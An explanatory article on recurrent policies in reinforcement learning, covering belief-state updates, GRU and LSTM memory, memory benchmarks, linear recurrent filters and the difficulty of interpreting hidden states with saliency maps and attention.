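# Interpretability and performance of recurrent neural networks in reinforcement learning

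## Recurrent policies and what it means to interpret them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error to act in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot. At each time step the agent receives an *observation* (such as the pixels of a game screen), takes an *action*, and receives a numerical *reward*. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action, and the agent learns by adjusting this rule to increase the expected return. Many algorithms multiply a reward that arrives k steps later by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that earlier rewards count for more.

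A *recurrent policy* is a neural network policy that carries a vector of numbers, the *hidden state*, from one time step to the next. The hidden state is the agent's memory. It can raise the return in tasks where the current observation leaves out relevant information, but it also makes the agent's choices hard to explain, because nobody assigns a meaning to its numbers.

### Acting on partial information

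In the simplest setting, a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the agent observes the full state of the environment, and the next state and the reward depend only on that state and the action. The agent then needs no memory, because some policy that depends only on the current state achieves the best possible discounted return. In a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the agent's observation does not reveal the full state.

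*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces the problem of partial observability with the example of a robot in a large office building. The robot sometimes fails to move when it tries to, and it sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. It may be nearly certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but not know which. A *memoryless policy*, which chooses actions from the current observation alone, has to do the same thing in every place that looks the same.

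What the robot needs is a *belief state*, the probability distribution over the environment's possible states given all past observations and actions. Kaelbling and colleagues work through a case small enough to check by hand. Four squares lie in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west; a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent starts with probability 1/3 on each of squares 1, 2 and 4, moves east, and does not see the goal. From square 2 it would very probably have reached the goal, so most of that possibility drops out, and the belief becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east with the same result it is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The general rule is

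b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

where b(s) is the old probability of state s, T is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and O is the probability of observing o on arrival in s′. The sum carries the old belief forward through the move, O reweights it by the new observation, and the denominator makes the results add up to 1.

The belief state is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that no further detail of the past would help the agent collect more reward. It is also a memory that a person can read, at least when there are few states, because every number has a label. For example, the 0.74 is the probability that the agent is on square 4.

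Few learning agents can compute the belief, though. The update requires T and O, which an agent that learns from experience does not have, and the calculation becomes intractable when the state space is very large or continuous. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) explains that, for these reasons, practical algorithms work from the *history*, the complete sequence of observations and past actions. The history grows at every step, and a recurrent network compresses it into a vector of fixed size.

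### One time step of a recurrent policy

*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) has a convenient notation. A feature extractor (a convolutional network, if the observation is an image) turns the observation o into a feature vector f. The network combines f with the old hidden state h to get the new one, h′ = δ(f, h). It then uses the hidden state to compute the policy π, a probability distribution over the available actions, and draws an action from π. At the next time step, h′ takes the place of h. In the smallest networks that Koul and colleagues trained, f has 4 entries, h has 8, and there are 4 actions.

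Like the belief update, this update combines the old memory with the newest observation to produce a new memory. Lambrechts and colleagues build their study on this parallel, though their networks also receive the previous action. Unlike the belief update, which is fixed by Bayes' rule, δ is learned in training.

The function δ is usually a gated unit. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, set out the two common types. The *gated recurrent unit* (GRU) consists of four equations:

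- reset gate: r = σ(W_r f + U_r h)
- update gate: z = σ(W_z f + U_z h)
- candidate state: h̃ = tanh(W f + U(r ⊙ h))
- new hidden state: h′ = (1 − z) ⊙ h + z ⊙ h̃

The matrices W and U hold the learned weights. The function σ squashes any number to between 0 and 1, tanh squashes it to between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so each entry of the hidden state has its own gate values. The reset gate controls how much of the old state enters the candidate. When it is near 0, the candidate depends almost entirely on the current observation, as if the sequence had just begun. The update gate blends the old state with the candidate, and *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) compares it to a valve that mixes hot and cold water. Suppose an entry holds 0.8 and the candidate is −0.4. With z = 0.1 the new value is 0.68, and with z = 0.9 it is −0.28. An entry whose update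 gate stays near 0 therefore keeps its value over many steps. The convention is worth checking before interpreting a trained network's gates, because in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) the update gate measures how much of the old state is kept, the reverse of the equation above.

The *long short-term memory* (LSTM) is older and keeps a separate memory cell c beside the hidden state:

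- c′ = (forget gate) ⊙ c + (input gate) ⊙ c̃
- h′ = (output gate) ⊙ tanh(c′)

Here c̃ is the candidate content. In a GRU, the fraction of its old value that an entry keeps and the fraction of the candidate that it takes in always add up to 1. An LSTM sets the two fractions independently, so an entry can keep all of its old value and still add new content. The LSTM's output gate can also block part of the cell from reaching the rest of the network, so reading h alone does not show everything the LSTM has stored.

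Chung and colleagues compared the LSTM and the GRU with an ungated tanh unit, which overwrites its content at every step, in networks of nearly equal size. The tasks were sequence prediction, not reinforcement learning. All three performed similarly on the music data. On raw speech in sequences of 8,000 samples, the average negative log-probability on test data (lower is better) was 7.62 for the tanh network, 1.26 for the LSTM and 0.88 for the GRU. The LSTM beat the GRU on another speech dataset, and Chung and colleagues did not conclude which of the two was better overall.

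### Training, and what it leaves out

Recurrent networks learn by *backpropagation through time*. The network runs over a recorded sequence, and a loss function scores its outputs. Lambrechts and colleagues use the deep recurrent Q-network algorithm, in which the network estimates the discounted future return of each action. The loss is the squared difference between that estimate and a target, which is the reward received plus the discounted best estimate at the next step. Backpropagation through time treats the recurrent network as one very deep network with a copy of the same weights for every time step. It works backwards from the loss through the hidden states to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the loss, so an error at step 50 can change what the network stores at step 3. The gradient is multiplied by another factor at each step back, and in an ungated network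 it mostly shrinks towards zero. In a GRU, the additive term (1 − z) ⊙ h gives the gradient a path along which it shrinks far less when z is small.

Nothing in this procedure rewards a hidden state that people can read. The loss depends on the hidden state only through the outputs, so two networks with the same outputs get the same score however they store the past. For example, swapping two entries of a GRU's hidden state, together with all the weights attached to them, gives a network that acts identically. Training does shape what the memory contains. Lambrechts and colleagues found that, during training, hidden states come to share more information with the belief about the variables that matter for control. But the network can encode that information in any form its later layers can use.

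In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that people ask for interpretability in supervised learning when the formal objective omits something they care about. This clearly applies to a reinforcement learning agent trained only to maximize return.

### Three meanings of interpretability

Lipton also argued that the word "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas. A decade later, the field still has no agreed classification, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers. For recurrent policies, it helps to distinguish three kinds of work.

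A policy can be *readable by design*. The designer restricts it to a short decision tree or a small machine with a handful of memory states, so people can read the same policy that acts. A puzzle from Kaelbling and colleagues illustrates a readable memory, although they calculated the policy exactly from a known model instead of training it. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It receives a reward of 10 for opening the right door and a penalty of 100 for opening the wrong one. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and correctly reports the tiger's side 85% of the time. The best policy for an agent that starts with no information is to listen until one side leads by two reports, then open the other door. After a single report, the tiger is on the reported side with probability 0.85, and opening the other door would give an average reward of −6.5. After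 two reports that agree, the probability is 0.97 and the average reward is about 6.7. The agent only has to remember a running count of how far one side leads. A recurrent network could follow the same rule with that count spread across all the entries of its hidden state.

A *surrogate* is a simpler model trained to imitate an existing policy, either to explain it or to replace it. According to the survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), making a policy interpretable by design restricts the model's complexity, while explaining it after training usually leaves its accuracy intact but makes simple and satisfying explanations harder to derive. *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) adds a practical difficulty with each approach. Decision trees that imitate neural networks often have to grow too deep for people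 to follow. Readable policies that learn directly from reward are simpler, but their training is less stable or needs built-in assumptions about the task.

Finally, one can *analyse the network itself* without changing or replacing it, as Lambrechts and colleagues do with their measurements. Such an analysis does not reduce the return, since the original policy goes on acting, but it typically yields a fact about the memory ("it carries information about the agent's position") rather than a rule that a person could follow from observation to action.

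The boundary between inherently understandable policies and surrogates is not sharp. Saulières counts 54 works on the former and 34 on the latter, and places Koul and colleagues among the surrogates. Yet their method inserts discrete components into the trained network itself, and they object to earlier extraction methods because those produced a separate proxy. A policy can also be hard to understand even when its form is readable. Lipton's test is whether a person could work through the whole model in reasonable time, and by that test a deep decision tree may do worse than a compact neural network. Rules about individual pixels are also hard to interpret, which is why Kohler and colleagues want policies defined over objects.

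Explanations can also be *local*, accounting for one decision, or *global*, describing the policy as a whole. A local explanation of a memoryless policy can be based on the current observation. A recurrent policy may act differently on two identical observations, so a local explanation has to include the hidden state, which carries information from the past. For example, "It turned left because entry 5 of the hidden state was 0.7" explains very little without knowing what raises and lowers entry 5, and that is already knowledge about the policy as a whole.

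### Fidelity

*Fidelity* is how closely a surrogate or explanation matches what the original policy does. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) gives the standard version, in which the original's output counts as the correct answer whether or not it was a good one. For policies, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) uses the share of states in which both choose the same action:

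F = (1/|S|) · Σₛ 1{π_surrogate(s) = π_original(s)}

With a recurrent original the comparison has to run over histories, since the observation alone does not settle the action.

A surrogate with high fidelity can still have a low return. If it agrees with the original policy on 99% of steps and the disagreements are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step episode without a disagreement, and opening one wrong door can carry a penalty of 100. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a related problem in networks that predict numbers. Surrogates with high fidelity to a network failed to reproduce its accuracy advantage over simpler models, and several did worse than linear models trained directly on the data. A surrogate can also outperform the neural policy it imitates, as a decision tree did in the *SILVER* experiments on Ms. Pac-Man.

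High fidelity can also be easy to achieve. *ReShap* (2026) reports action agreement separately from return for three kinds of surrogate. It omits one of them for one training algorithm on two games because the recorded play contained fewer than two distinct actions. A rule that always chose that one action would match all of the recorded play but would not explain why the network settled on it.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which argues for models that are readable by design, raises a stronger objection. It holds that no explanation can have perfect fidelity to the original model, and that even a near-perfect imitation may rely on completely different features. The first claim seems too strong for policies with a handful of actions, where a far simpler rule can sometimes match every recorded choice. But the point about features stands,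 so agreement in behaviour is much stronger evidence of what the agent will do in situations like those tested than of how the network chooses its actions.

A method can do well on one of three measures and badly on another: the return of the readable policy, its fidelity to the original, and what a person learns from it. The return lost when a readable form replaces or restricts a policy is the *price of interpretability*. It need not be positive, as with the Ms. Pac-Man tree, and it probably depends strongly on the task. In the tiger problem, lowering the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65% raises the required lead from two reports to five, so the machine that keeps count must be larger. For recurrent policies, the question is how much return an agent gives up for a given gain in understanding, and how this varies across tasks.

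## Why memory raises performance, and when a recurrent network is needed

Memory raises an agent's return when two histories end in the same observation but require different actions. Researchers have long tested recurrent agents on the *T-maze*, a small task that isolates this situation so cleanly that one can calculate the value of memory by hand.

### One bit in a corridor

A cue at the first step of each episode shows the agent whether the reward is to the left or to the right. Each cue appears in half of the episodes. The agent then walks down a corridor of identical-looking cells to a junction, where the correct turn gives a reward of 1 and the wrong turn gives 0.

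At the junction, a memoryless policy receives the same observation in both kinds of episode. If it turns left with probability p, its average return is 0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5 for any p, so training cannot raise it. An agent that remembers the cue averages 1.0.

One bit is enough for this. A *finite-state controller* is a policy whose memory is one of a finite number of nodes, with explicit rules for choosing actions and changing nodes. The T-maze needs two nodes, L and R:

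| Node before | Observation | Node after | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| either | left cue | L | walk on |
| either | right cue | R | walk on |
| L | corridor | L | walk on |
| R | corridor | R | walk on |
| L | junction | L | turn left |
| R | junction | R | turn right |

A person can check this machine in a minute, and it works in a corridor of any length.

A GRU with a hidden state of 32 numbers can follow the same policy. The cue moves the hidden state into one of two regions of a 32-dimensional space, the update gates keep it there, and the output layer selects left in one region and right in the other. The bit may be stored in a single entry or in a weighted sum of all 32, and its encoding can change from step to step. If an entry's update gate stays at z and its candidate value is 0, the entry keeps a fraction (1 − z)ᵏ of its value after k steps. After 100 steps, that is about 37% for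 z = 0.01 and 0.003% for z = 0.1. "Left" can therefore correspond to a different vector in every cell of the corridor. Someone who prints the hidden state at the junction gets 32 decimals and has to use the output weights to work out that only one distinction among them matters.

The network also has to learn to hold the bit. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, trained agents on MemoryChain, which is roughly a T-maze without the navigation. The agent receives a one-bit cue, then a run of zeros, and must then report the cue. After 10 million training steps, GRU agents succeeded every time with delays of up to 128 steps. Agents with a linear recurrent unit (LRU), a newer design whose hidden state changes by a linear rule, did so with delays of up to 512. The two-node machine has no such limit, so on this task the readable policy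 also performs better. But whoever writes the machine already knows that the cue matters, which the agent has to discover.

### Why exact memory fails at scale

The belief state is an exact memory for any POMDP with a known model, but updating it takes a lot of computation when there are many states. The update sums over every old state for every new state, so N states require about N² multiplications per step. For the row of four squares in the previous section, that is 16. In RockSample, a classic planning problem, an agent moves around a grid of rocks, each good or bad, and tests them with a noisy sensor whose reliability depends on distance. A grid of 11 × 11 squares with 11 rocks has 121 positions and 2¹¹ combinations of good and bad rocks, which gives 247,808 states and about 61 billion multiplications per step. Skipping transitions with zero probability saves much of this work, but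 each extra rock still doubles the length of the belief vector.

Planning is harder still, because the agent needs an action for every belief it might reach. Each step multiplies the number of possible histories by the number of actions times the number of observations. With four actions and two observations, there are more than a billion (8¹⁰) histories after ten steps, and each may lead to a different belief. In some problems many histories lead to the same belief, but most problems lack the structure for this. In the tiger problem, ten reports can arrive in 1,024 sequences but lead to only 11 beliefs, because the belief depends only on how many more reports favor one side than the other.

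Over an unlimited horizon, the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every POMDP whether some policy's expected return exceeds a given threshold. If rewards are discounted, a planner can still come close to the best return by ignoring everything beyond a distant horizon, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of that horizon.

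A recurrent network avoids these computational demands by keeping only an approximate summary of the history. A GRU with 32 hidden entries and 4 input features needs about 3,500 multiplications per step, regardless of the number of states in the environment or the length of the episode. However, the summary is not guaranteed to keep what the agent will need later.

### Recurrent agents against specialised methods

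For some years, papers that proposed specialised methods for particular kinds of POMDP often included a recurrent agent as a baseline and reported that it did badly. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2022), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, suspected that the implementations were at fault. They tuned a recurrent agent carefully and ran it on 21 environments from those papers, including simulated robots with hidden velocities, robots with unknown friction, and games with delayed rewards. It did at least as well as the specialised methods on 18 of the 21.

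Ni and colleagues' agent lost most clearly to variBAD, a method that learns an explicit estimate of which task it currently faces, on two simulated robots, Ant-Dir and Humanoid-Dir. They were not very surprised, because their agent used an off-policy algorithm, which learns from stored past experience. Such algorithms also did worse than the on-policy kind variBAD uses when the robots could observe everything.

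Several design choices mattered:

- **Separate memories.** Many agents contain an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future return. When the two shared one recurrent network, the agent failed to learn either of the two simple tasks used for this test, probably because the critic's gradients swamped the actor's.
- **The learning algorithm.** Replacing one off-policy algorithm (TD3) with another (SAC) raised the return on a four-legged robot with hidden velocities from 311 to 2,124.
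- **Inputs.** Feeding past rewards to the network raised the return on a walking robot from 982 to 1,345. The rewards probably helped to reveal the robot's hidden speed.
- **Length of the training sequences.** Cutting it from 64 steps to 5 raised the return on another walking task from 121 to 264, while on a different benchmark a longer sequence did better.

These are the largest effects that Ni and colleagues found for each choice, so typical effects are smaller. Choosing between LSTM and GRU generally made little difference. Most of the performance gap between good and bad recurrent agents therefore came from factors other than the memory cell, so it is risky to credit the memory when one agent beats another.

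### Why many popular tasks are poor evidence

Ni and colleagues found that agents that could see the hidden part of the state often scored lower than recurrent agents that could not. They attribute this to hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), which they had tuned only for the recurrent agents. Whatever the cause, if seeing the full state does not raise scores on a task, a recurrent agent's score on that task cannot show that its memory has recovered missing information.

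Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, made this point a requirement. They call an environment *memory improvable* if an agent with more state information outperforms one with less, all else being roughly equal. Many masked-control tasks, which hide the positions or velocities of a simulated robot, do not meet this definition. On two of them, recurrent agents that saw only positions outperformed memoryless agents that saw everything. Scores also changed with the width of the network and the number of environment copies run in parallel, though neither is related to missing information.

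Atari games are weak tests of memory for a different reason. A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, but researchers usually treat four consecutive frames as the full state, so an agent has little need for a long memory. Some recurrent Atari policies even ignore their observations. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2025) reports that many memory agents have still been tested only on fully observable tasks, such as Atari with stacked frames.

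Tao and colleagues built a suite called POBAX from tasks that pass their test. In its version of Battleship, for example, one agent learns only whether its last shot hit, while a second sees a grid of all its past hits and misses, which is what perfect memory would give it. Their scores set a floor and a ceiling, and a good memory should close the gap between them. An agent that saw the ships themselves would do better, but no memory could match it. Across the suite, which also includes the T-maze, RockSample and mazes, three memory-based algorithms all scored between the floor and the ceiling.

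Cherepanov and colleagues designed tasks that cannot be solved from the current view alone. Their MIKASA-Robo benchmark has 32 tabletop tasks for a robot arm. In one, the robot sees a ball before cups cover it, and must later touch the cup with the ball under it. In another, it sees a coloured cube and must later pick out that colour from as many as nine. They sort the tasks by whether they require memory for objects, places, order, or many items at once, because an agent that can remember one colour for a long time may still fail to recall a sequence.

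The most informative design so far is probably the paired task. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built games in two versions, one that shows the full state and one that hides part of it, with the same rules and the same format of observation. They measure two quantities:

- *Observability gap* = return of the memory agent on the full version − its return on the partial version
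- *Memory bias* = return of the memory agent on the full version − return of a memoryless agent on the full version

The first is the loss from having to infer what the agent cannot see. The second is the effect of adding a memory where none is needed. Rearranging the two definitions gives

return on the partial version = memoryless return on the full version + memory bias − observability gap

so two agents can arrive at the same return in different ways. This happened with two recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and a simplified GRU called MinGRU, which scored 0.469 and 0.471. Gated DeltaNet's gap was 0.090 smaller, so it was better at recovering hidden information, but its bias was 0.091 more negative. The bias was negative for all seven of the memory designs they tested. Memory has a price even before anyone tries to explain it.

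Part of that disadvantage may come from *value smearing*. In the fully visible games, only the current screen matters for future reward, yet screens from the first two-thirds of the episode substantially influenced the agent's value estimates in every game. Adding noise to a single past frame could also change an agent's choices long afterwards. These results do not prove that smearing causes the negative bias. Smearing also matters for explaining an agent's decisions, since a hidden state may affect them through information that is irrelevant to the task.

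### Recurrent networks, transformers and state-space models

Recurrent networks now have two main competitors. A *transformer* keeps a record of past steps and retrieves information from them using *attention*, a learned way of weighting the steps. A *state-space model* such as Mamba carries a hidden state forward as a GRU does, but the new state depends linearly on the old one, so a computer can process all the steps of a training sequence in parallel.

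In *RLBenchNet*, Smirnov and Gu (2025) trained all of these with the same learning algorithm and roughly the same number of parameters. The table gives average final returns for some of their tasks. In tasks marked "masked", they removed all velocities from the observation.

| Task | One observation | Last four observations | LSTM | GRU | Transformer-XL | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid Memory-S11 | – | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
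| CartPole, masked | 49 | 459 | 485 | 449 | 282 | 434 |
| LunarLander, masked | 17 | 190 | 124 | 205 | 245 | 43 |
| Breakout (Atari) | 221 | 373 | 328 | 332 | 180 | 239 |
| HalfCheetah, fully visible | 3,919 | 3,116 | 3,997 | 2,745 | 3,241 | 3,718 |

No single design is best on every task. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the LSTM and the GRU each score more than nine times as much as a network that sees one observation. A network that sees four stacked observations does about as well as the LSTM and the GRU, because two successive positions are enough to estimate velocity. On HalfCheetah, a fully observable running task, a memoryless network comes within 2% of the best score, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs.

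Memory-S11 is essentially a T-maze: the agent sees an object, walks down a corridor, and must choose the matching object at the end. The LSTM and the GRU scored near 0.5, about the same as guessing. The task requires remembering only one bit, which both networks surely have the capacity to store. GRU agents held one bit for 128 steps in MemoryChain, so the failure more likely lies in training than in capacity. Smirnov and Gu used a single recurrent layer and mostly default settings, and given Ni and colleagues' results, it would be rash to judge recurrence by these scores. The differences in speed and memory use are clearer. The LSTM trained at 604 steps per second on average, compared with 1,856 for Transformer-XL and 2,455 for Mamba-2, but Transformer-XL used about nine times as much GPU memory as the LSTM.

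A transformer that keeps its whole history also needs more storage with every step, which is a problem for an agent that runs indefinitely. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, combined the two approaches in *recurrent summary memory*. Their transformer attends to the current segment of at most 32 steps and to a summary of everything earlier. When the segment is full, the network computes a new summary from the old one and the segment, then clears the segment. The agent's memory stays at about 250 kilobytes, whereas a full history grows by 6 kilobytes per step. In runs of 4,000 steps, eight times as long as the training tasks, this agent outperformed a full-history transformer, a GRU and the other memories tested, using about 1% of the full history's storage. Copying the summary from one task into another shifted the agent's behaviour towards the first task,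 which is good evidence that the agent uses the summary's content. The summary is hard for a person to interpret, though, because it consists of 1,024 unlabelled numbers, 32 times as many as in the GRU above.

Whether a recurrent network is needed depends mostly on how far back the relevant information lies. If the distance is short and fixed, a memoryless network with a few stacked observations is enough. If the distance can grow with the episode, as when an agent has to count cards or remember which squares it has uncovered in Minesweeper, any fixed window eventually becomes too short and the agent needs memory to carry the information forward. A recurrent network can provide this memory, but so can a transformer that sees the full history and, in some tasks, a small finite-state controller that matches the recurrent policy's return. A recurrent network is one way to learn what to store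 when nobody knows this in advance.

### Whether the recurrent weights need training

Some of the recurrent network's weights may not even need to be learned. In the study that included MemoryChain, Wang and colleagues gave GRUs and LRUs random recurrent weights and never changed them. They trained only the rest of the agent: the output network, the image encoder where there was one, and small "mixer" layers after each recurrent layer. The idea comes from *reservoir computing*, in which a fixed random network turns a sequence into a rich set of signals and only the part that reads them is trained.

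This can work because a random memory still holds traces of the past. For an LRU fed directly with observations, the hidden state is

hₜ = B oₜ + Λ B oₜ₋₁ + Λ² B oₜ₋₂ + …

where B is a fixed matrix and Λ multiplies each entry by its own number λ, of size less than 1. Each entry is then a fading sum of past observations. With |λ| = 0.99, a cue retains 28% of its strength after 128 steps and 0.6% after 512; with |λ| = 0.999, it retains 60% after 512. A trained output network can pick the cue out of entries that fade slowly enough.

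In MemoryChain, the frozen GRU matched the trained one, with perfect recall up to 128 steps, and the frozen LRU managed 256 steps against 512. Average returns elsewhere were close:

| Benchmark | LRU, trained | LRU, frozen | GRU, trained | GRU, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPGym (18 settings of small memory tasks) | 0.458 | 0.464 | about 0.44 | 0.386 |
| Masked robot control (7 settings) | 832 | 792 | 843 | 773 |
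| POPGym Arcade (4 games from pixels) | 0.624 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.643 |

Freezing cut the number of trainable parameters by 47% to 70%. The frozen GRU's return was 5% to 11% lower than the trained GRU's. The frozen LRU's return was 5% lower than the trained LRU's in one benchmark and higher in the other two.

However, calling the memory "frozen" overstates how little it learned. In a stack of recurrent layers, the trained mixers determine what reaches the next layer, and so what that layer stores. Freezing the mixers as well reduced the LRU's POPGym score from 0.464 to 0.392. The masked-control tasks are also a type that Tao and colleagues criticised. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which frozen networks failed on several counting tasks. The MemoryChain result is the most convincing because the task requires memory.

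If the recurrent weights are random, there is no reason to expect a meaningful algorithm in them, and whatever the agent has learned about using its past must be in the trained parts. However, a random mixture of past observations is no easier to interpret than a learned one.

### Linear memory, and whether it is easier to read

The success of LRUs and state-space models is puzzling in light of the belief update, which is not linear. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation that starts by taking logarithms. Let w(s) be the logarithm of the belief in state s, leaving out the division that makes the beliefs add up to 1. The update becomes

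w′(s′) = log Σₛ T(s, a, s′) exp(w(s)) + log O(s′, a, o)

The logarithm of a sum is generally not linear in w. But if transitions are deterministic and exactly one state s leads to s′, the sum has a single term, the logarithm undoes the exponential, and w′(s′) = w(s) + log O(s′, a, o). Each step is then a linear operation on the memory that moves the old scores to new positions and adds the evidence from the latest observation. This first *filter* (a rule for tracking a hidden state) reproduces the belief exactly. If several states can lead to the same successor, a version for environments without actions still works, but it also needs a short window of recent observations.

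If an environment alternates between states A and B, and a sensor is right 90% of the time, the whole memory reduces to one number, d = w(A) − w(B). At each step, d first changes sign because the states swap. It then rises by 2.20, the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1, if the sensor reads A, or falls by 2.20 if it reads B. Starting from d = 0, a reading of A gives d = 2.20, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9 for A. If the next reading is B, d becomes −4.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.988 for B.

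This filter breaks down if the environment sometimes slips. After 100 consistent readings, d has a size of about 220, and if the environment then fails to switch once, it takes about 100 correct readings to correct the error. The second filter, for transitions that are nearly deterministic, therefore lets old evidence fade:

w′(s′) = (1 − δ) w(s) + δ log O(s′, a, o)

where s is the state that normally leads to s′. In the example, d can no longer grow beyond 2.20, and with δ = 0.1, seven correct readings repair the same error. Zhao and colleagues prove that if irregular transitions occur with a small probability proportional to ε, and δ shrinks suitably along with ε, then the filter's long-run rate of naming the wrong state falls in proportion to ε log(1/ε). The best possible nonlinear filter improves at the same rate. The proof requires that every observation has some chance of occurring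 in each recurring state, and that the observations eventually distinguish those states. With actions, each action must amount to a near-perfect reshuffling of the states.

The test of the second filter used RingWorld, a game with 12 positions on a ring, four actions that sometimes overshoot or slip, and four beacons that indicate roughly where the agent is. Agents that used the filter as their memory quickly reached a strong return, close to that of agents given the exact belief. Both memories came from knowledge of the environment, though. The theorems show that a good linear memory exists under these conditions, but they don't show that training finds it. They also provide little information about very random environments, where memory may not help much anyway. For example, if the two-state environment picks its next state by a fair coin toss, the past carries no information about the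 present, so an agent can use only the latest reading.

The filters are readable because each number is a score for a named state, so a person can look up which position the agent's memory favours and by how much. A trained linear network has no such labels. Just as a GRU's entries can be swapped without changing what it does, a linear network's entries can be mixed by replacing its hidden state h with Sh, for any invertible matrix S, and adjusting the other weights. Linearity does make some questions easier to answer. The sizes of the numbers λ in an LRU show directly how long each entry holds information, whereas a GRU's gates vary with the input, but they don't show what the entry stands for. A trained network may also use far more numbers than the task requires. In RingWorld, which has 12 states, a standard linear memory trained from scratch needed 256 entries and still performed worse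 than the 12 labelled scores.

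## What a hidden state costs in explanation, and how the cost is measured

Any large neural network is hard to explain because its output depends on thousands of learned weights. If the network has no memory, its current action depends only on the current observation, so a person can alter part of the observation and check whether the action changes. This check can miss the cause of a recurrent network's action, because the action also depends on a hidden state that carries information from earlier observations.

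### What recurrence adds

Imagine a robot that searches two rooms for a key. It stands in a hall between two open doors, goes into the left room, finds nothing, returns to the same spot and goes right. The camera image in the hall is identical both times, so the robot's different choices must come from its memory.

The cause of an action may also lie many steps back. Suppose a delivery robot passes a wet-floor sign at step 3 and takes a detour at step 200. To find the cause, a researcher could alter each of the 200 observations in turn and rerun the network. But if the robot passed two such signs and either was enough to cause the detour, altering one would change nothing, and the researcher would have to try up to 19,900 pairs. It is also unclear which observations should follow an altered one. If the researcher keeps the recorded observations, the network may receive a sequence that could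 never occur. If the robot instead chooses new actions from that step on, it may never reach the place where it took the detour.

Finally, the hidden state has "no preconceived semantics" (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021, *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*). Suppose an agent has to remember whether it holds a key (k is 1 or 0) and whether a door is open (d is 1 or 0). It could store h₁ = (k + d)/2 and h₂ = (k − d)/2. The agent loses no information, because the output layer can recover k as h₁ + h₂ and d as h₁ − h₂. But a person who reads h₁ = 0.5 learns only that exactly one of the two facts is true. Neither entry represents the key alone, and a second training run from different random weights would probably produce a different mixture.

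### Saliency maps

The common remedy is a *saliency map*, a picture that highlights the parts of the image that affect the agent's choice. One method blurs a small patch of the image around position (i, j) and measures how much the policy changes:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(blurred image) − π(original image)‖²

If a blur shifts the probabilities of left and right from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the patch scores 0.09. Repeating this across the image gives the map.

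For a recurrent agent, a saliency map covers only one frame. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) ran a trained agent for more than 200 frames and then blurred only the last one. The agent's memory of the earlier frames stayed fixed, so the map shows what mattered in the last frame given what the agent already remembered. At the junction of a T-maze, such a map can't highlight the cue, because the cue is no longer in the image.

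People also read too much into saliency maps. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers used the maps and found that the resulting explanations were often subjective and unfalsifiable. It then tested such claims on Atari games by asking what the agent would do if the scene were different, and concluded that the maps are better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

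### An agent that queries the image

Mott and colleagues built a map into the agent itself. Their agent receives visual information only through *attention*, and its memory decides what to attend to. At each time step:

1. A convolutional network followed by a recurrent layer turns the frame into a grid of 27 × 20 cells. Each cell has a "key" of 8 numbers and a "value" of 120 numbers, and a fixed 64-number code for the cell's position extends both.
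2. An LSTM with 256 hidden units holds the agent's main memory. A small network computes four *queries* of 72 numbers each from the LSTM's state at the previous time step.
3. The agent scores every cell by the inner product of the query and the cell's key. A softmax turns the 540 scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and these weights form the attention map.
4. The agent averages the cells' values using these weights, which gives one *answer* of 184 numbers for each query.
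5. The LSTM takes in the answers, the queries, the last action and the last reward. It updates its state and produces the policy.

In symbols, if q is the query and Kᵢⱼ and Vᵢⱼ are the key and value of cell (i, j), then

Aᵢⱼ = exp(q · Kᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(q · K)  and  answer = Σ Aᵢⱼ Vᵢⱼ

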